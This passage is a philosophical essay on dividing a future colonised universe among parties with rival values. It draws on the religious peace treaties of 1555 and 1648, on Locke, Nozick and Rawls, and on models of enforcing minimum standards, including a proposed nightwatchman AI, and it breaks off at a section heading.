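According to RETOPEA's *Augsburg 1555*, the treaty began a long period of peace in the German lands that ended only in 1618. A serious exception arose from the clause on bishops, which King Ferdinand had imposed on the emperor's authority after the two sides failed to agree on it. When the Archbishop of Cologne turned Protestant and tried to keep his lands, Catholic and Protestant forces fought over them from 1583 to 1588, and the Catholics won. The archbishop was also one of the seven electors who chose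 the emperor, so his conversion could have upset the balance of the whole empire by giving Protestants a majority among them.

*Augsburger Religionsfrieden 1555* describes the treaty as a compromise whose many omissions and ambiguities led to later conflicts. The treaty also excluded every other creed, including the Reformed church. According to the Christian Classics Ethereal Library, Protestant leaders in Bohemia obtained a letter from the emperor in 1609 that promised free worship and the right to build churches in royal towns. The religious situation there was the immediate cause of the Thirty Years' War.

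The right to emigrate protected subjects, but it was costly to use. A subject who left could take his family and sell his property, after paying his back taxes. German History Intersections' *Ius emigrandi of the Religious Peace of Augsburg (1555)* shows that lords also kept their customary right to charge serfs for their freedom. The poorest subjects therefore had the hardest time leaving.

The Westphalian negotiators chose 1 January 1624 as a benchmark. Whoever held church property on that date kept it or got it back. Subjects who had practised their religion in a territory in 1624 could continue to do so, even under a ruler of the other faith. The Library of Congress's *The Peace of Westphalia* (2017) adds that those without that right could still worship at home and raise their children in their own religion. The treaty text published by German History in Documents and Images also forbids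 guilds, hospitals and graveyards from turning people away because of their faith. In four cities, including Augsburg, Catholics and Protestants divided public offices equally.

These protections had limits. The treaty still set rules for the property of subjects whose lord ordered them to leave, and in the 1730s the Archbishop of Salzburg expelled more than 20,000 Protestants. Most of them resettled in Prussia, whose king had offered them land. Even so, the arrangement remained the basis of religious coexistence in the empire until 1803. According to Forschungsstelle "Westfälischer Friede", the treaty shaped German statehood for far longer than any constitutional law since.

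The Peace of Augsburg lasted 63 years and the Peace of Westphalia 155. One likely reason is that conversions mattered less after 1648. Under the Augsburg rules, converting a prince could win his whole territory. The Westphalian rules protected subjects' worship as it stood in 1624, even if their ruler later converted. But the rules don't fully explain the longer peace, because thirty years of war had also exhausted all sides, and Sweden and France were parties to the treaties.

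A divided universe could copy the benchmark by fixing who owns each region as of a certain date and ignoring later conversions. That would remove any territorial reward for preaching, but it wouldn't discourage missionaries who care only about winning converts.

### Whether force can produce belief

One of Locke's arguments should make universalist parties less inclined to fight. He held that God wants sincere faith, which depends on inward conviction. Prison and confiscation can make a man profess a belief, but they give him no reason to think it is true. A conqueror who wanted believers would therefore get hypocrites, and Locke thought hypocrisy would only add to their sins.

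The opposing view had a long history. Goldie recounts in *Locke on Religious Toleration* that St Augustine read Jesus's words "compel them to come in", from a parable in Luke's Gospel, as permission to coerce people who had strayed from the church.

Jonas Proast, an Anglican clergyman, found a gap in Locke's reasoning. In *A Third Letter concerning Toleration*, he defends his claim that force can help "indirectly and at a distance". The state can fine people who stay away from church, and those who then attend may hear arguments that convince them. Jolley (2017), in *Why Shouldn't We Compel Them to Come In?*, compares this to Pascal's advice that people who can't believe at will should go to Mass and mix with the faithful, because people pick up faith from those around them.

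History seems to support Proast. Forethought gives the example of the Mormon Church, which ended polygamy in 1890 under heavy pressure from the US government, after its president reported a revelation. Whatever church members felt then, most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy, presumably sincerely. In *Locke, Toleration and the Rationality of Persecution*, Waldron (1988) judges Locke's argument "inadequate and unconvincing".

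According to Tate, Locke abandoned this argument in his replies to Proast and turned to others. *Locke and the politics and theology of toleration* gives it only a supporting role in his theory in the first place.

Another of Locke's arguments is more useful to a settlement. In letters collected in *Locke on Toleration* (2010), he points out that rulers can't know for certain which religion is true, so they have to act on what they believe. If the true religion may use force, every ruler will conclude that his own religion may. In another letter in the collection, he insists that Proast can't avoid this by limiting force to rulers with good grounds for their belief, because each ruler will judge his own grounds.

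This gives even a party that is completely sure of its creed a reason to accept a general ban on forced conversion, as long as it could be forcibly converted itself. A party strong enough to win everywhere does not have this reason.

Locke's argument about sincerity has two further weaknesses in a divided universe. It offers no protection against people who only want rival worship to stop, since force can close temples. It also depends on Locke's view of human understanding. A party that could rewrite minds, or create new ones that believed from the start, wouldn't need to persuade anyone. Locke might deny that such belief was worth having, but a missionary party might disagree.

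Locke also refused toleration to atheists, because he thought promises couldn't bind them, and to churches whose members owed obedience to a foreign prince. He also excluded people who ask for toleration only until they are strong enough to seize power. This last exclusion is hard to apply to a settlement, because a missionary party that signs while it is weak may be planning to seize power later, and nobody can easily tell in advance. Locke thought that oppression, rather than religion, drives people to revolt, which suggests that excluding suspected cheats could provoke the kind of revolt it was meant to prevent.

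### Persuasion across borders

Even if a settlement forbids forced conversion, missionaries can still try to persuade people. Tomasik asks when persuasion is good for both sides and when it only moves support from one group to another. His example is an activist who tries to persuade supporters of the death penalty that it is wrong. Many of the people she persuades with evidence and careful argument will be glad to have heard her, but they have good reason to resent it if she uses deceptive images, ominous music or smears.

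Some people don't want to be persuaded, and Tomasik thinks everyone is like this sometimes. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because the present Gandhi doesn't want anyone killed. When people resist a change in their values, the persuader gains at their expense. Two lobby groups that rely on underhanded methods would both do better if they each moved some of their spending to a cause they agree on.

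There is no outside standard for which methods are underhanded. Tomasik imagines Farmer Joe, who supports slavery and regards any attempt to change his mind, even by sound argument, as an attack. Tomasik suggests that abolitionists might offer Joe something he wants, such as a couple of shirts, in return for letting them try to persuade him. Joe might accept, since his side has little chance of winning anyway. A missionary party that only wanted a hearing could offer a reluctant region a similar trade.

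The Augsburg treaty took a stricter line. In the translation from University of Oregon's *The Religious Peace of Augsburg, 1555*, no Estate "shall try to persuade the subjects of other Estates to abandon their religion". (The Estates were the princes and cities that signed.)

There is a reasonable case for a ban like this. When each side suspects the other of stealing its people, preaching can start a war, and it is easier to stop preachers at a border than to enforce a rule about fair argument. Forethought also raises the possibility of ideas so catchy that a person who considers one is likely to adopt it and then become less open to changing their mind again. A region facing messages designed by much cleverer neighbours might be wise to refuse them all, and some settlements might block contact between regions altogether.

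But a treaty that bans proselytizing protects rulers better than it protects their subjects. A ruler who forbids missionaries may be shielding his people from manipulation or keeping them from hearing an argument they would have welcomed. The ban also frustrates the missionaries who are easiest to satisfy, those who only want people to hear their message. They could live happily beside unbelievers if they were allowed to speak to them.

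The Westphalian treaty suggests a compromise. It let subjects who had no right to public worship at home attend services in a neighbouring territory and send their children to schools of their own faith abroad. A similar rule for regions would let people travel outside their region to hear a message but bar others from sending it to them uninvited. This roughly matches Tomasik's distinction, because people who seek out a preacher presumably want to listen. The rule would not help someone whose upbringing ensured that she would never think of asking.

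### How values spread without persuading anyone

A creed can also gain influence because its followers save more or have more children. Forethought points out that people who care about the distant future have reason to do both, so their values may slowly come to dominate. If a faith has 1% of the population and grows by 1% a year while everyone else grows by 0.5%, it will make up half the population after a little over 900 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't think this process reliably favours good values, since patient people can have mistaken values. There also may not be time for it to happen if people make the major decisions soon.

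Fixed borders limit this kind of growth, because a faith that multiplies within its own region eventually fills it. Growth matters more before a settlement, when it increases a party's bargaining power, or if there is no settlement and unclaimed galaxies go to whoever arrives first.

Some people who write about space settlement expect such a race to select against concern about suffering. A party that cares only about creating happiness can expand as fast as possible, but one that also wants to prevent suffering has to be careful, because expansion might cause some suffering for every unit of happiness it produces. The careful party may stop to work out whether the programs that run its probes can suffer, how to avoid wars with other colonisers, and how to keep its own values from becoming cruel. If its members instead join the faster party and ask it to slow down, they may lose their influence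 over it.

The opposing argument is that good values barely slow a coloniser, because it can postpone acting on them. A probe needs engines, fuel, factories and a huge store of information whatever its makers want. Adding an instruction to create happy lives later might increase the stored data by one part in a billion and slow the probe by one part in a trillion. After 10 billion light years, it would be a hundredth of a light year behind, or about four days. Chance differences in the routes would matter far more. The limit on how far anyone can travel keeps the loss small, whereas in an endless race a party with even a tiny handicap would eventually lose almost everything.

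This reply is strong for happiness, because a party can create happy people later, but weaker for suffering, because harm that happens on the way has to be prevented at the time. A party that waits 1,000 years to find out which programs suffer starts about 1,000 light years behind, a delay 100,000 times larger than the one from carrying extra instructions. If everyone leaves from Earth at the same speed and the first to arrive keeps the galaxy, the cautious party gets nothing. It could reduce the delay by doing its research before anyone is ready to launch. Nobody knows how much caution would be necessary, so the size of the effect is a guess.

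A settlement that assigns galaxies before launch, and that the parties keep to, would remove the cautious party's handicap. By waiting 1,000 years, that party would then lose only its share of the few galaxies that become unreachable in that time. But the faster party expects to do well without an agreement, so it will be harder to bring into negotiations and will want a large share in return for giving up the race.

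Even if one faith won the race and settled every galaxy with its own believers, its values might not last. Digital records can carry error-correcting codes, so a probe's instructions could reach the most distant galaxy almost unchanged. But Tomasik doubts that anyone can reliably preserve the goals of agents that keep learning for billions of years, and he expects the beliefs and values of galaxies that don't communicate to diverge.

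## Minimum standards that bind every region

If values drift over billions of years, a party that can live with its neighbours today may find their successors intolerable. The parties could guard against this with a minimum standard that binds every region, whoever owns it. Owners who met the standard could do as they liked. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the example of parents, who have a lot of authority in their own homes but may not torture a child there, even with the blinds drawn.

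The parties would have to agree on what the minimum standards forbid, whom they protect, who interprets them, and what residents can do when someone violates them. Three designs for dividing up human societies differ considerably on these points.

### Three designs

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick proposes a "framework for utopia" in which people can found any kind of community, join any that will admit them, and leave when they wish. A minimal state protects them from force, theft and fraud, and nobody may impose a vision of the good life on anyone else. The communities themselves can be very strict, for example by restricting which books circulate or insisting that members share everything equally. Members who stay have no right to be exempt from rules they dislike.

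Nozick supports this with a thought experiment in which you can create any world you like, but everyone in it can leave for a world of their own. You couldn't exploit them all for long, because they would set up the same world without you. In general, a world is stable only if no group of its members would do better on their own. The right to leave therefore also helps people who stay, because a ruler has to treat them well enough to keep them.

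The blogger Scott Alexander describes something similar in *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014). A wizard reveals a chain of empty islands, and like-minded groups settle them under their own charters. A central government, UniGov, forbids war and stops communities from harming each other in ways such as carbon emissions. It also lets each community keep out media it doesn't want. Anyone who wants to leave can get a free ticket out at a UniGov embassy, and UniGov burns the city of any community that uses coercion to keep someone from leaving.

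In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), John Rawls argues that liberal peoples should tolerate some societies that are not liberal, which he calls "decent" peoples. A decent people doesn't attack others, and its laws secure a short list of human rights. These include subsistence and security, freedom from slavery and forced labour, some liberty of conscience, personal property, and equal treatment of similar cases. It may reserve high office for one religion, but its officials must consult society's various groups and answer dissenters. If religious freedom is unequal, it must also let people emigrate and help them leave. Rawls holds that other peoples should leave a decent society alone. They may impose sanctions on a society that violates the listed rights, and in grave cases they may intervene by force.

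| | Nozick's framework | Archipelago | Rawls's decent peoples |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Force, theft, fraud, and holding people against their will | War, harmful spillovers, unwanted media, holding people against their will, and mistreating children | Aggression and violations of basic human rights |
| Whom it protects | Beings with whatever properties give humans their full rights | All residents, with extra rules for children | All members of each society |
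| Who decides | The minimal state | UniGov | Liberal and decent peoples, who accept the same principles |
| What a resident can do | Appeal to the state, or leave for a community that will have them | Go to an embassy and leave for free | Protest to officials, who must reply, or emigrate |

Nozick's tolerance of strict communities depends partly on their size. He argues that a small community may insist that everyone conform, because its members can't avoid seeing conduct that offends them. This justification doesn't apply to a nation, he thinks, so a nation should let people opt out of its rules without leaving. A region containing millions of galaxies is much more like a nation than a small community, so by Nozick's reasoning its residents should also be able to opt out without leaving.

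### Whom the right to leave protects

The right to leave is useful only to someone who knows of other places, wants to go, can get out and has somewhere to go. An adult who grew up elsewhere and later joined a strict community knows the alternatives. A free ticket, which the serfs of Augsburg did not have, gets her out.

Someone who leaves her community still needs another that will take her. In Nozick's thought experiment, no world admits a person who would take more from it than she gives, so someone who needs a lot of care might be refused everywhere. Nozick accepts that a misfit with no alternative has to conform, and thinks nobody has violated that person's rights. Alexander proposes a capital city that must admit everyone. In a divided universe, every region would need such a refuge nearby, because few people could wait millions of years to reach one.

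Children may not know that other places exist. *Nozick's Utopia and the Problem of Children* objects that parents in an isolated community might neglect a child's education so badly that she couldn't cope anywhere else. Nozick admits that some communities may try to keep members ignorant of the alternatives. Alexander adds that an abused child may believe she is evil, or that leaving would betray her family. His UniGov therefore enforces strict laws on child-rearing and makes every child take a class about the other communities, which ends with directions to the nearest UniGov representative. Alexander doesn't claim this is a perfect solution.

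The class is an exception to the rule that communities may keep out unwanted ideas. Alexander says it gives children a basic, non-brainwashed view of the world, but somebody has to decide what that view contains, and a religious community might call it missionary work. *Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* reports a related objection by the political theorist Chandran Kukathas, who thinks a minimal state is a poor guardian for Nozick's framework. A state that secures the right to leave has to decide how that right works, including whether a mother who leaves can take her children with her. It also has to collect taxes, which could ruin communities that produce little surplus.

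Created minds may know about the alternatives and still not want to leave, because their maker designed them that way. Nozick noticed this problem in his thought experiment. People created to want above all to live in your world will stay even as "abject slaves", and no rival world can attract them by offering better treatment. He therefore forbids describing a world so that its inhabitants' wish to live there follows logically. A creator could still give them a past that would cause the same wish, so Nozick also rules out anything the creator knows would have that effect. He would exclude any other loophole that someone found.

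A loophole that can be patched harmlessly in a thought experiment could let someone make real slaves in a civilisation that can write minds. Nozick lists our inability to create people at will as one of the ways the real world differs from his model, but that difference would not hold for such a civilisation. The rule against causing people to want to stay is also too broad to use as a law. Parents who raise a child to love her home know that she may want to stay as a result, and few people would call that enslavement.

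Such minds might not protest either. Forethought points out that people won many past reforms by striking, marching and arguing on their own behalf, and that someone could design digital minds that never complain. The essay likewise notes that chickens can't organise, though humans kill about 200 million of them a day.

A wild animal can run from a predator, but it can't ask to live in a different ecosystem. Nozick gives the right to leave only to what he calls "rational" beings. *Nozick's Libertarian Theory of Justice* describes a broader view of rights, in which duties to an individual can rest on their interests as well as their will. On that view, minimum standards could cover a being that will never choose where to live.

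To protect children, created minds and animals, a minimum standard has to forbid particular kinds of treatment, and someone else has to complain on their behalf when it is violated. Rawls's list does better here than a bare right to leave, because it gives a child a right to food and safety whether or not she could ever emigrate. But Rawls wrote for human societies, so the parties would have to extend his list to other beings, and they may disagree about which computations can suffer, or even about whether suffering is the right test. Carlsmith is open to respecting sophisticated agents that have preferences but no consciousness, while a strict negative utilitarian would see no reason to.

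### When every party would accept a floor

A party will accept a floor if the settlement, floor included, is better for it than its baseline. Let $b$ be the party's baseline and $s$ the value to it of a settlement without a floor. If obeying the floor costs the party $c$, and it values the other parties' obedience at $h$, it will sign when

$$c < (s - b) + h.$$

For a party with only local values, $h$ is zero, so it must lose less from the floor than it gains from the settlement as a whole. An objector may gain nothing from a settlement without a floor, so $s - b$ is negative and $h$ has to make up the difference.

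Suppose three parties are negotiating. The nature lovers want planets full of real wild animals. The exotic party wants to run enormous numbers of learning programs, some of which suffer severely. The objectors have an additive objection to severe suffering. They value their own region at 10. Without a minimum standard, they would value the suffering programs at −60 and the wild animals at −20.

If the parties don't agree, they will fight. The objectors have a one in four chance of winning. If they win, they can prevent all the suffering and score 10. If they lose, they score −70, so the fight is worth −50 to them on average. It is worth 30 to each of the others.

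The parties consider two minimum standards. The first bans programs that suffer severely. Obeying it would mean giving up little, because painless programs can do nearly the same work. The second bans all severe suffering, including that of wild animals.

| Outcome | Nature lovers | Exotic party | Objectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 30 | 30 | −50 |
| Division with no floor | 50 | 50 | −70 |
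| Division with a ban on suffering programs | 49 | 47 | −10 |
| Division with a ban on all severe suffering | 5 | 47 | 10 |

Without a minimum standard, the objectors would rather fight than settle. Under the ban on suffering programs, the exotic party loses 3 and the nature lovers lose 1, but the objectors join the settlement and all three parties finish well above their baselines. Under the wider ban, the nature lovers would lose 45, more than the 20 they stand to gain from the settlement, so they would refuse it.

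Because the objection is additive, an intermediate floor is also possible. Suppose the nature lovers' satisfaction grows with the square root of the number of wild planets. If the floor bans suffering programs and also limits the nature lovers to 40% of the wild planets they had planned, they keep about 63% of their satisfaction, or about 31, which is just enough to make them sign. The animals' suffering falls from 20 to 8, so the objectors score 2 instead of −10. The exotic party still gets 47.

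### Absolute and rival objectors

Now suppose the objection is absolute, with a fixed penalty of 80 if anyone suffers severely anywhere. Banning suffering programs alone, or limiting wild planets alone, leaves the objectors at −70, the same as with no floor. Fighting is still worth −50 to them, so they will sign only if the floor covers everything they reject, which the nature lovers can't accept. The exotic party could have accepted either restriction, but it loses the settlement too unless it and the nature lovers can make a deal without the objectors.

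An absolute objection causes this trouble only when it rules out something that another party values highly. A refusal to be copied, for example, rarely causes it, because other parties rarely place a high value on copying the one who refuses.

Rival objectors can make demands that no minimum standard could jointly satisfy. For example, one party might insist that every habitable planet should have life on it, while another insists that nobody should spread life to any new planet. No region with a habitable, lifeless planet can satisfy both. This conflict doesn't arise if the objectors only want to forbid things, because an empty region breaks no prohibition.

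Even compatible prohibitions can together rule out most uses of resources. If each of 20 parties independently banned a tenth of all possible uses, only about 12% would remain legal, since $0.9^{20} \approx 0.12$. Real parties' bans would overlap much more. Nearly everyone would ban torture, for example, and that ban rules out no more uses when 20 parties want it than when one does.

Clauses that only one or two parties want do the most to undermine a division, because each requires everyone to agree on another contested question. If the parties kept adding clauses, they would eventually be negotiating a single policy for the whole universe, and the borders would hardly matter.

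### What a majority might ban

So far each party has been free to refuse a minimum standard. Suppose instead that ten parties decide by majority vote what to forbid. Nine of them find some practice slightly distasteful and would each gain 1 from a ban. The tenth values the practice at 50. The ban passes nine votes to one, producing a total gain of 9 and a loss of 50.

MacAskill and Moorhouse of Forethought think majority rule could close off the most valuable futures in this way, even if power is widely shared. This can happen without hostility, because the nine parties may never have thought much about the practice and have no use for it themselves. A party with unusual tastes has the most to gain from a region of its own, and is also the most likely to lose a vote about what regions may contain.

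Requiring everyone's consent would protect the tenth party, but it would also let any party block the whole agreement. The minimum standards would also be hard to improve later. If researchers discovered after a thousand years that a common program suffers, the region that used it most could veto a ban.

The parties could exempt some subjects from majority vote, as the Peace of Westphalia did for religious disputes in the imperial assembly. A majority might be allowed to protect a newly discovered victim but not to ban something just because outsiders dislike it. This would help the tenth party if its practice harmed nobody, but it wouldn't settle disputes about whether there is a victim.

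### Thin floors and neutrality

Liberals have good reasons to keep the minimum standards limited. Carlsmith, who calls nosy preferences "meddling", imagines a sect of kind, law-abiding people who spend their spare money on paperclips and stack the boxes in their back gardens. Their neighbours may think this is a waste, but on liberal principles it is none of their business. Carlsmith contrasts the sect with aliens in a Yudkowsky story who eat their own conscious children. Liberals do intervene across borders to stop things like that, usually because someone inside the border is violating another person's boundaries.

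This suggests a test for each proposed clause, which is whether the practice wrongs anyone inside the region. Torture fails it and paperclips pass.

*Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* has an argument against going further. Alexander distinguishes a strict principle of harm, which covers little more than violence and theft, from a loose one that also covers indirect harm to society. Tobacco advertising is a plausible case of indirect harm. But once indirect harm counts, opponents of gay marriage or of religious schools can describe what they dislike as harmful too, and the arguments never end. People then go back to fighting over who may control whom, which liberalism was supposed to prevent. (Distance would remove many indirect harms. A tobacco advertisement in a galaxy that you never hear from can't tempt you to smoke.)

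Carlsmith adds that the more value differences we accept as grounds for coercion, the more coercion we will have, unless everyone ends up with the same values. Nozick held in his later work that a society may compel people to follow only an "ethics of respect", consisting of rights against interference, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*.

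The objectors can reply that even minimum standards aren't neutral between moral views. Nozick says that if you are miserable because you know nonconformists exist, they have not harmed you. That answers people who complain about their own misery, but someone who objects to torture in a distant galaxy isn't complaining about how she feels. Minimum standards may cover her concern, but only because torture has a victim. They wouldn't help a conservationist who thinks it wrong to dismantle an untouched planet but can't point to anyone it harms. A missionary would say that the standards protect people's bodies but not their souls.

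Carlsmith concedes that liberalism isn't fully neutral and that people have to draw on particular human values to decide where its limits lie. Nozick argues instead that a rule can be neutral even if it burdens some people more than others, as long as it has an independent justification. That is reasonable within a society that accepts the justification, but the parties to a settlement disagree about whether to accept it.

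Rawls hoped to avoid the problem by choosing rights that peoples outside the liberal tradition could also accept. His list has wide appeal, but part of the agreement comes from his definitions. He defines a decent people as one that respects these rights, among other conditions, so a people that rejects them is an outlaw and its disagreement doesn't count against the list.

Minimal standards also permit some very bleak futures. Carlsmith imagines the paperclip sect growing rich through honest trade until it controls most of the galaxies, while everyone else keeps plenty of room and nobody breaks a rule. He would regard this as a catastrophic waste, though a very different kind of wrong from murder or theft. He also mentions a future in which every conscious being dies out or loses its property through lawful competition. Fixed shares would make either outcome less likely, unless owners could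 sell them.

The better argument for limited minimum standards is that more parties can accept them. How limited they should be then depends on who is bargaining. Someone who insists on universal conformity won't agree to any standards that others could accept. Nozick remarked that "you can't satisfy everybody" and saw no way to include such people in his framework.

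## Enforcing a common standard across cosmic distances

Parties that agree on a minimum standard still have to enforce it in every region. This requires noticing a breach, telling others about it, and arriving in time to stop it, all of which are harder over long distances.

### Detection, communication and response

It is hard to tell from far away what a computer is computing. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), an essay on governing a civilisation spread over many galaxies, gives the example of a deal between Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy. Earl will spend some of his resources on hedonium, which is matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and in return Andy will run copies of Earl. From space, a computer running copies of Earl probably looks much like one running hedonium, so Earl can't tell whether Andy is keeping his promise. Someone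 who objects to creating suffering minds would have the same trouble detecting a computer that runs them.

Sending a message is easier. Tomasik cites a table showing that a receiver could pick up a 22-terawatt signal from about 720 light years away. (Humanity used about 10 terawatts in the 1970s.) Because range grows with the square root of power, he suggests passing messages along a chain of relays. But by the same rule, a direct signal across 55 million light years would take only about 0.03% of the Sun's output, which a civilisation that had captured a few stars could easily supply.

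The delay is a bigger problem than the power. A footnote to Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* cites Kevin Kohler's observation that past empires held together with communication delays of up to about three months, roughly the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia in the nineteenth century. A message to the nearest star would take more than four years.

If a region $d$ light years away breaches the standard, the news takes $d$ years to reach the enforcer, and a police ship takes at least another $d$ years to get there. A breach in a galaxy 2 million light years away would go unanswered for at least 4 million years. Somebody must also be willing to enforce the standard, and Forethought expects nearby galaxies to strengthen their own defences and not intervene.

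Enforcers might also lose when they arrive. If defending a star system is much easier than attacking one, the owners of different regions have little to fear from each other, which is good for a territorial settlement. But Forethought points out that the rest of the universe might then be unable to stop a region's owners from creating astronomical amounts of suffering.

Forethought concludes that no government spanning galaxies could work by detecting offences from afar and punishing them afterwards. This seems too strong for an additive objector. If a region would otherwise have broken the rule for 10 billion years, stopping it after 4 million would prevent more than 99.9% of the harm, so late enforcement would still be very valuable to her if the police could defeat the region. An absolute objector would gain nothing from it, because what she objects to would already have happened.

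### A congress of galaxies

The parties would also need a way to interpret and change their rules. Tomasik imagines a congress at the centre of the Virgo Supercluster, a collection of galaxies that includes our own and is about 110 million light years across. Each galaxy transmits digital copies of its representatives. Copies from the most distant galaxies take 55 million years to arrive, and the congress's decisions take another 55 million years to get back. A trillion years would allow about 10,000 rounds. Tomasik credits Andres Gomez Emilsson with pointing out that this ignores the expansion of space, so the real number may be lower.

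The most distant members of the congress could take part in only about 150 rounds, roughly half of them in the first 12 billion years. Light that leaves now can cover at most 16.5 billion light years, measured in present distances, and each round uses up 110 million of them. Gravity may hold some of the inner galaxies together, and those galaxies could keep meeting. The galaxies could hold more rounds by sending new representatives before the old ones returned, but each new group would know less about what the congress had already decided.

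For minds that run a thousand times faster than ours, each round would feel like 110 billion years.

A congress for a single galaxy is more practical. The Milky Way is 100,000 light years across, so a round would take about 100,000 years. Tomasik notes that one galaxy still has plenty of stars to bargain over. Every galaxy could hold its own congress, but an objector who wanted the same rule everywhere would then need representatives in all of them.

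### Inspectors and mixed populations

A congress could send members of every faction back to each galaxy as inspectors. They would need their hosts' cooperation, and Tomasik asks what would stop the hosts from destroying them. The hosts might have to prove to the next congress that they hadn't interfered, but he isn't sure anyone could verify that. Inspectors who travel as radio signals are especially vulnerable because they can't do anything until the hosts' computers run them. Dishonest hosts could run them inside a simulation of a galaxy that follows the standard. Inspection would mostly catch violations by hosts who were careless or wanted to stay on good terms with other galaxies.

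Tomasik thinks mixing the factions might work better. If animal welfarists and people who want wild ecosystems left alone both live in every galaxy, in numbers proportional to their overall strength, they can watch each other at close range and settle most disputes locally. This is a bit like the four German cities where Catholics and Protestants shared public offices after 1648.

Mixed populations help more with detecting violations than with responding to them. A party with 1% of the people in each galaxy has witnesses everywhere, but may be unable to stop what they see. The balance between factions can also fail. Tomasik worries that conflict in some galaxies might lead one faction to eliminate another, and that other galaxies might not find out or be able to put things right. A minority could disappear peacefully too, if its members converted or the other factions grew faster.

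Mixing also removes much of the appeal of division, because a party that wanted its own region would instead share every region with its critics, who would need enough power there to interfere.

### Agreeing before the first probes leave

While everyone still lives around one star, bargaining is fast and the parties can check on each other. Tomasik writes that they could agree at that stage either to assign each faction its own part of the universe or to load every probe with the same compromise package and spread it evenly. Under the second agreement, nobody would gain by sending probes to extra galaxies, because those galaxies would get the same package as all the others.

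Either agreement requires that nobody leaves early, because a colony with a head start may be too strong to challenge by the time anyone else arrives. Forethought says enforcement has to be in place before the first probe that could win a race for territory leaves. Slow probes that can't copy themselves are harmless, but Forethought says nobody yet knows how capable a probe would have to be to win.

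Existing law could help a little with enforcement. The Outer Space Treaty limits how far states can extend their territory into space (Haqq-Misra 2023, *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty*) and requires them to oversee nongovernmental agencies. A government that has to supervise private launches could check what the probes carry, but only before they leave, and an inspection at launch doesn't stop the settlers' descendants from changing their minds a million years later.

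### Rules that travel with the settlers

One way to hold descendants to a common standard is to send exact copies of the decision-makers with them. *Far coordination*, an essay on how a civilisation could stay united when its parts can't communicate, starts from the fact that a computation has the same result everywhere. Colonists who face a new problem can therefore consult the copies to learn what the decision-makers at home would have decided, without waiting for a reply.

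The copies become less reliable with time, because the originals may change their minds, die or lose power, and small errors in the copies can add up. The essay suggests backups, repeated runs to catch random errors, and regular contact to update the copies, perhaps every million years. Regular contact works only for colonies fairly close to home. More distant ones would have to freeze the relevant values, either in the decision-makers themselves or in a constitution.

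If only the rulers freeze their values, the citizens may come to see their government as archaic or even monstrous, so they might have to freeze their values too. As a compromise, the essay proposes that people reflect for a very long time, fix a constitution, and let everything else change within it. Each galaxy or cluster would stay in contact internally but drift apart from the others.

It isn't clear that anyone can keep even a constitution stable for billions of years. Tomasik doubts that agents that keep learning can do this. *Weak point in most important century lock in* gives a more optimistic view of societies that are largely digital, because they could keep several copies of anything important and use them to undo any change.

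Even if the wording of a rule is preserved perfectly, someone still has to apply it. Suppose the rule forbids certain learning programs that suffer, and a billion years later a region builds minds that work differently. A fixed list of forbidden programs wouldn't cover them. An enforcer that could learn to recognise new kinds of suffering might, but it could also learn to misidentify it, and its other copies would then have to tell whether the change was an improvement or a fault.

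Forethought proposes that every probe carry a superintelligent AI that could enforce rules as well as advise. This AI is called a nightwatchman, after Nozick's minimal state. It would be powerful enough to win any conflict in the colony and would let no probe leave without a copy of itself. It would monitor how people used computers and other resources, prevent a short list of very serious harms, and otherwise leave the inhabitants alone. People in different star systems could also ask their nightwatchmen to enforce contracts, which would solve Earl's problem with Andy.

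This puts detection and response in the same place, so distance no longer delays them. But the nightwatchman has to be extraordinarily reliable. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, to be far below one. The surveillance would also be extensive, perhaps covering every large industrial facility, and some people would think this made the future worse in itself. A rule against suffering minds might require closer inspection, since a small computer could run such a mind.

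### Why absolute objections are so hard to satisfy

Suppose there are $N$ regions, and each independently has a probability $q$ of ever breaking the rule. The chance that all of them keep it is $(1-q)^N$, so the chance of at least one breach is

$$1-(1-q)^N \approx 1-e^{-Nq}.$$

The table gives the results for a billion regions.

| Chance that a given region ever breaks the rule | Expected number of breaches | Chance of at least one |
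|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1,000 | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 | 63% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.1 | 10% |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.01 | 1% |

An absolute objector cares about the last column. Even if each region has only a one in a billion chance of ever failing, she will probably not get what she wants. An additive objector cares about the share of regions that break the rule, which is one in a billion on average. In the two-party example, a mundane party with an additive objection of $k = 999$ would expect to lose about a millionth of a unit. With an absolute objection and a penalty of 999, it would expect to lose about 630 units.

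A one-in-a-billion failure rate is also very optimistic, because $q$ has to cover a region's entire history. If a region has a one-in-a-million chance of abandoning the rule in each million years, its chance of doing so within 10 billion years is about 1%. With 20 billion galaxies, that means about 200 million breaches.

The absolute objector couldn't solve this by conquering everyone, because her own descendants would have just as many chances to break the rule unless she left most of the conquered regions empty. If each inhabited region had a one-in-a-billion chance of breaking the rule, she would have to leave 99% of the billion regions empty to keep the chance of any breach to 1%.

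These figures assume that failures are independent. If every region instead ran the same enforcement software, with a one in a billion chance of containing a fatal flaw, the chance of any breach would fall from 63% to one in a billion, but any breach would happen everywhere. The expected number of breaches is one in both cases, so the additive objector has no reason to prefer either arrangement. The absolute objector should much prefer the identical software.

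Nobody could be that confident in new software. Suppose each design has a 1% chance of a fatal flaw. With one design, the chance that some region fails is 1%. This rises to about 10% with ten independent designs and about 63% with 100. An additive objector expects 1% of regions to fail however many designs there are, but using several makes it much less likely that all regions fail together. Forethought describes this as a trade-off between diversity and security. Identical nightwatchmen could all share one bug, but a wider range of designs raises the chance that one of them lets a star system go rogue.

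The risk of vacuum decay gives even parties with purely local values a reason to care what happens in other regions, as an absolute objector does. Vacuum decay is a hypothetical change in the structure of empty space that would destroy everything inside a bubble expanding at the speed of light. Forethought cites Damon Binder's estimate of about a 25% chance that anyone could trigger it deliberately with the most advanced technology possible. If they can, reckless actors in a single region could destroy everyone else within reach. Parties that don't care how their neighbours live would then still want them monitored, and might agree to an enforcer that could also prevent suffering.

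### The danger of a universal enforcer

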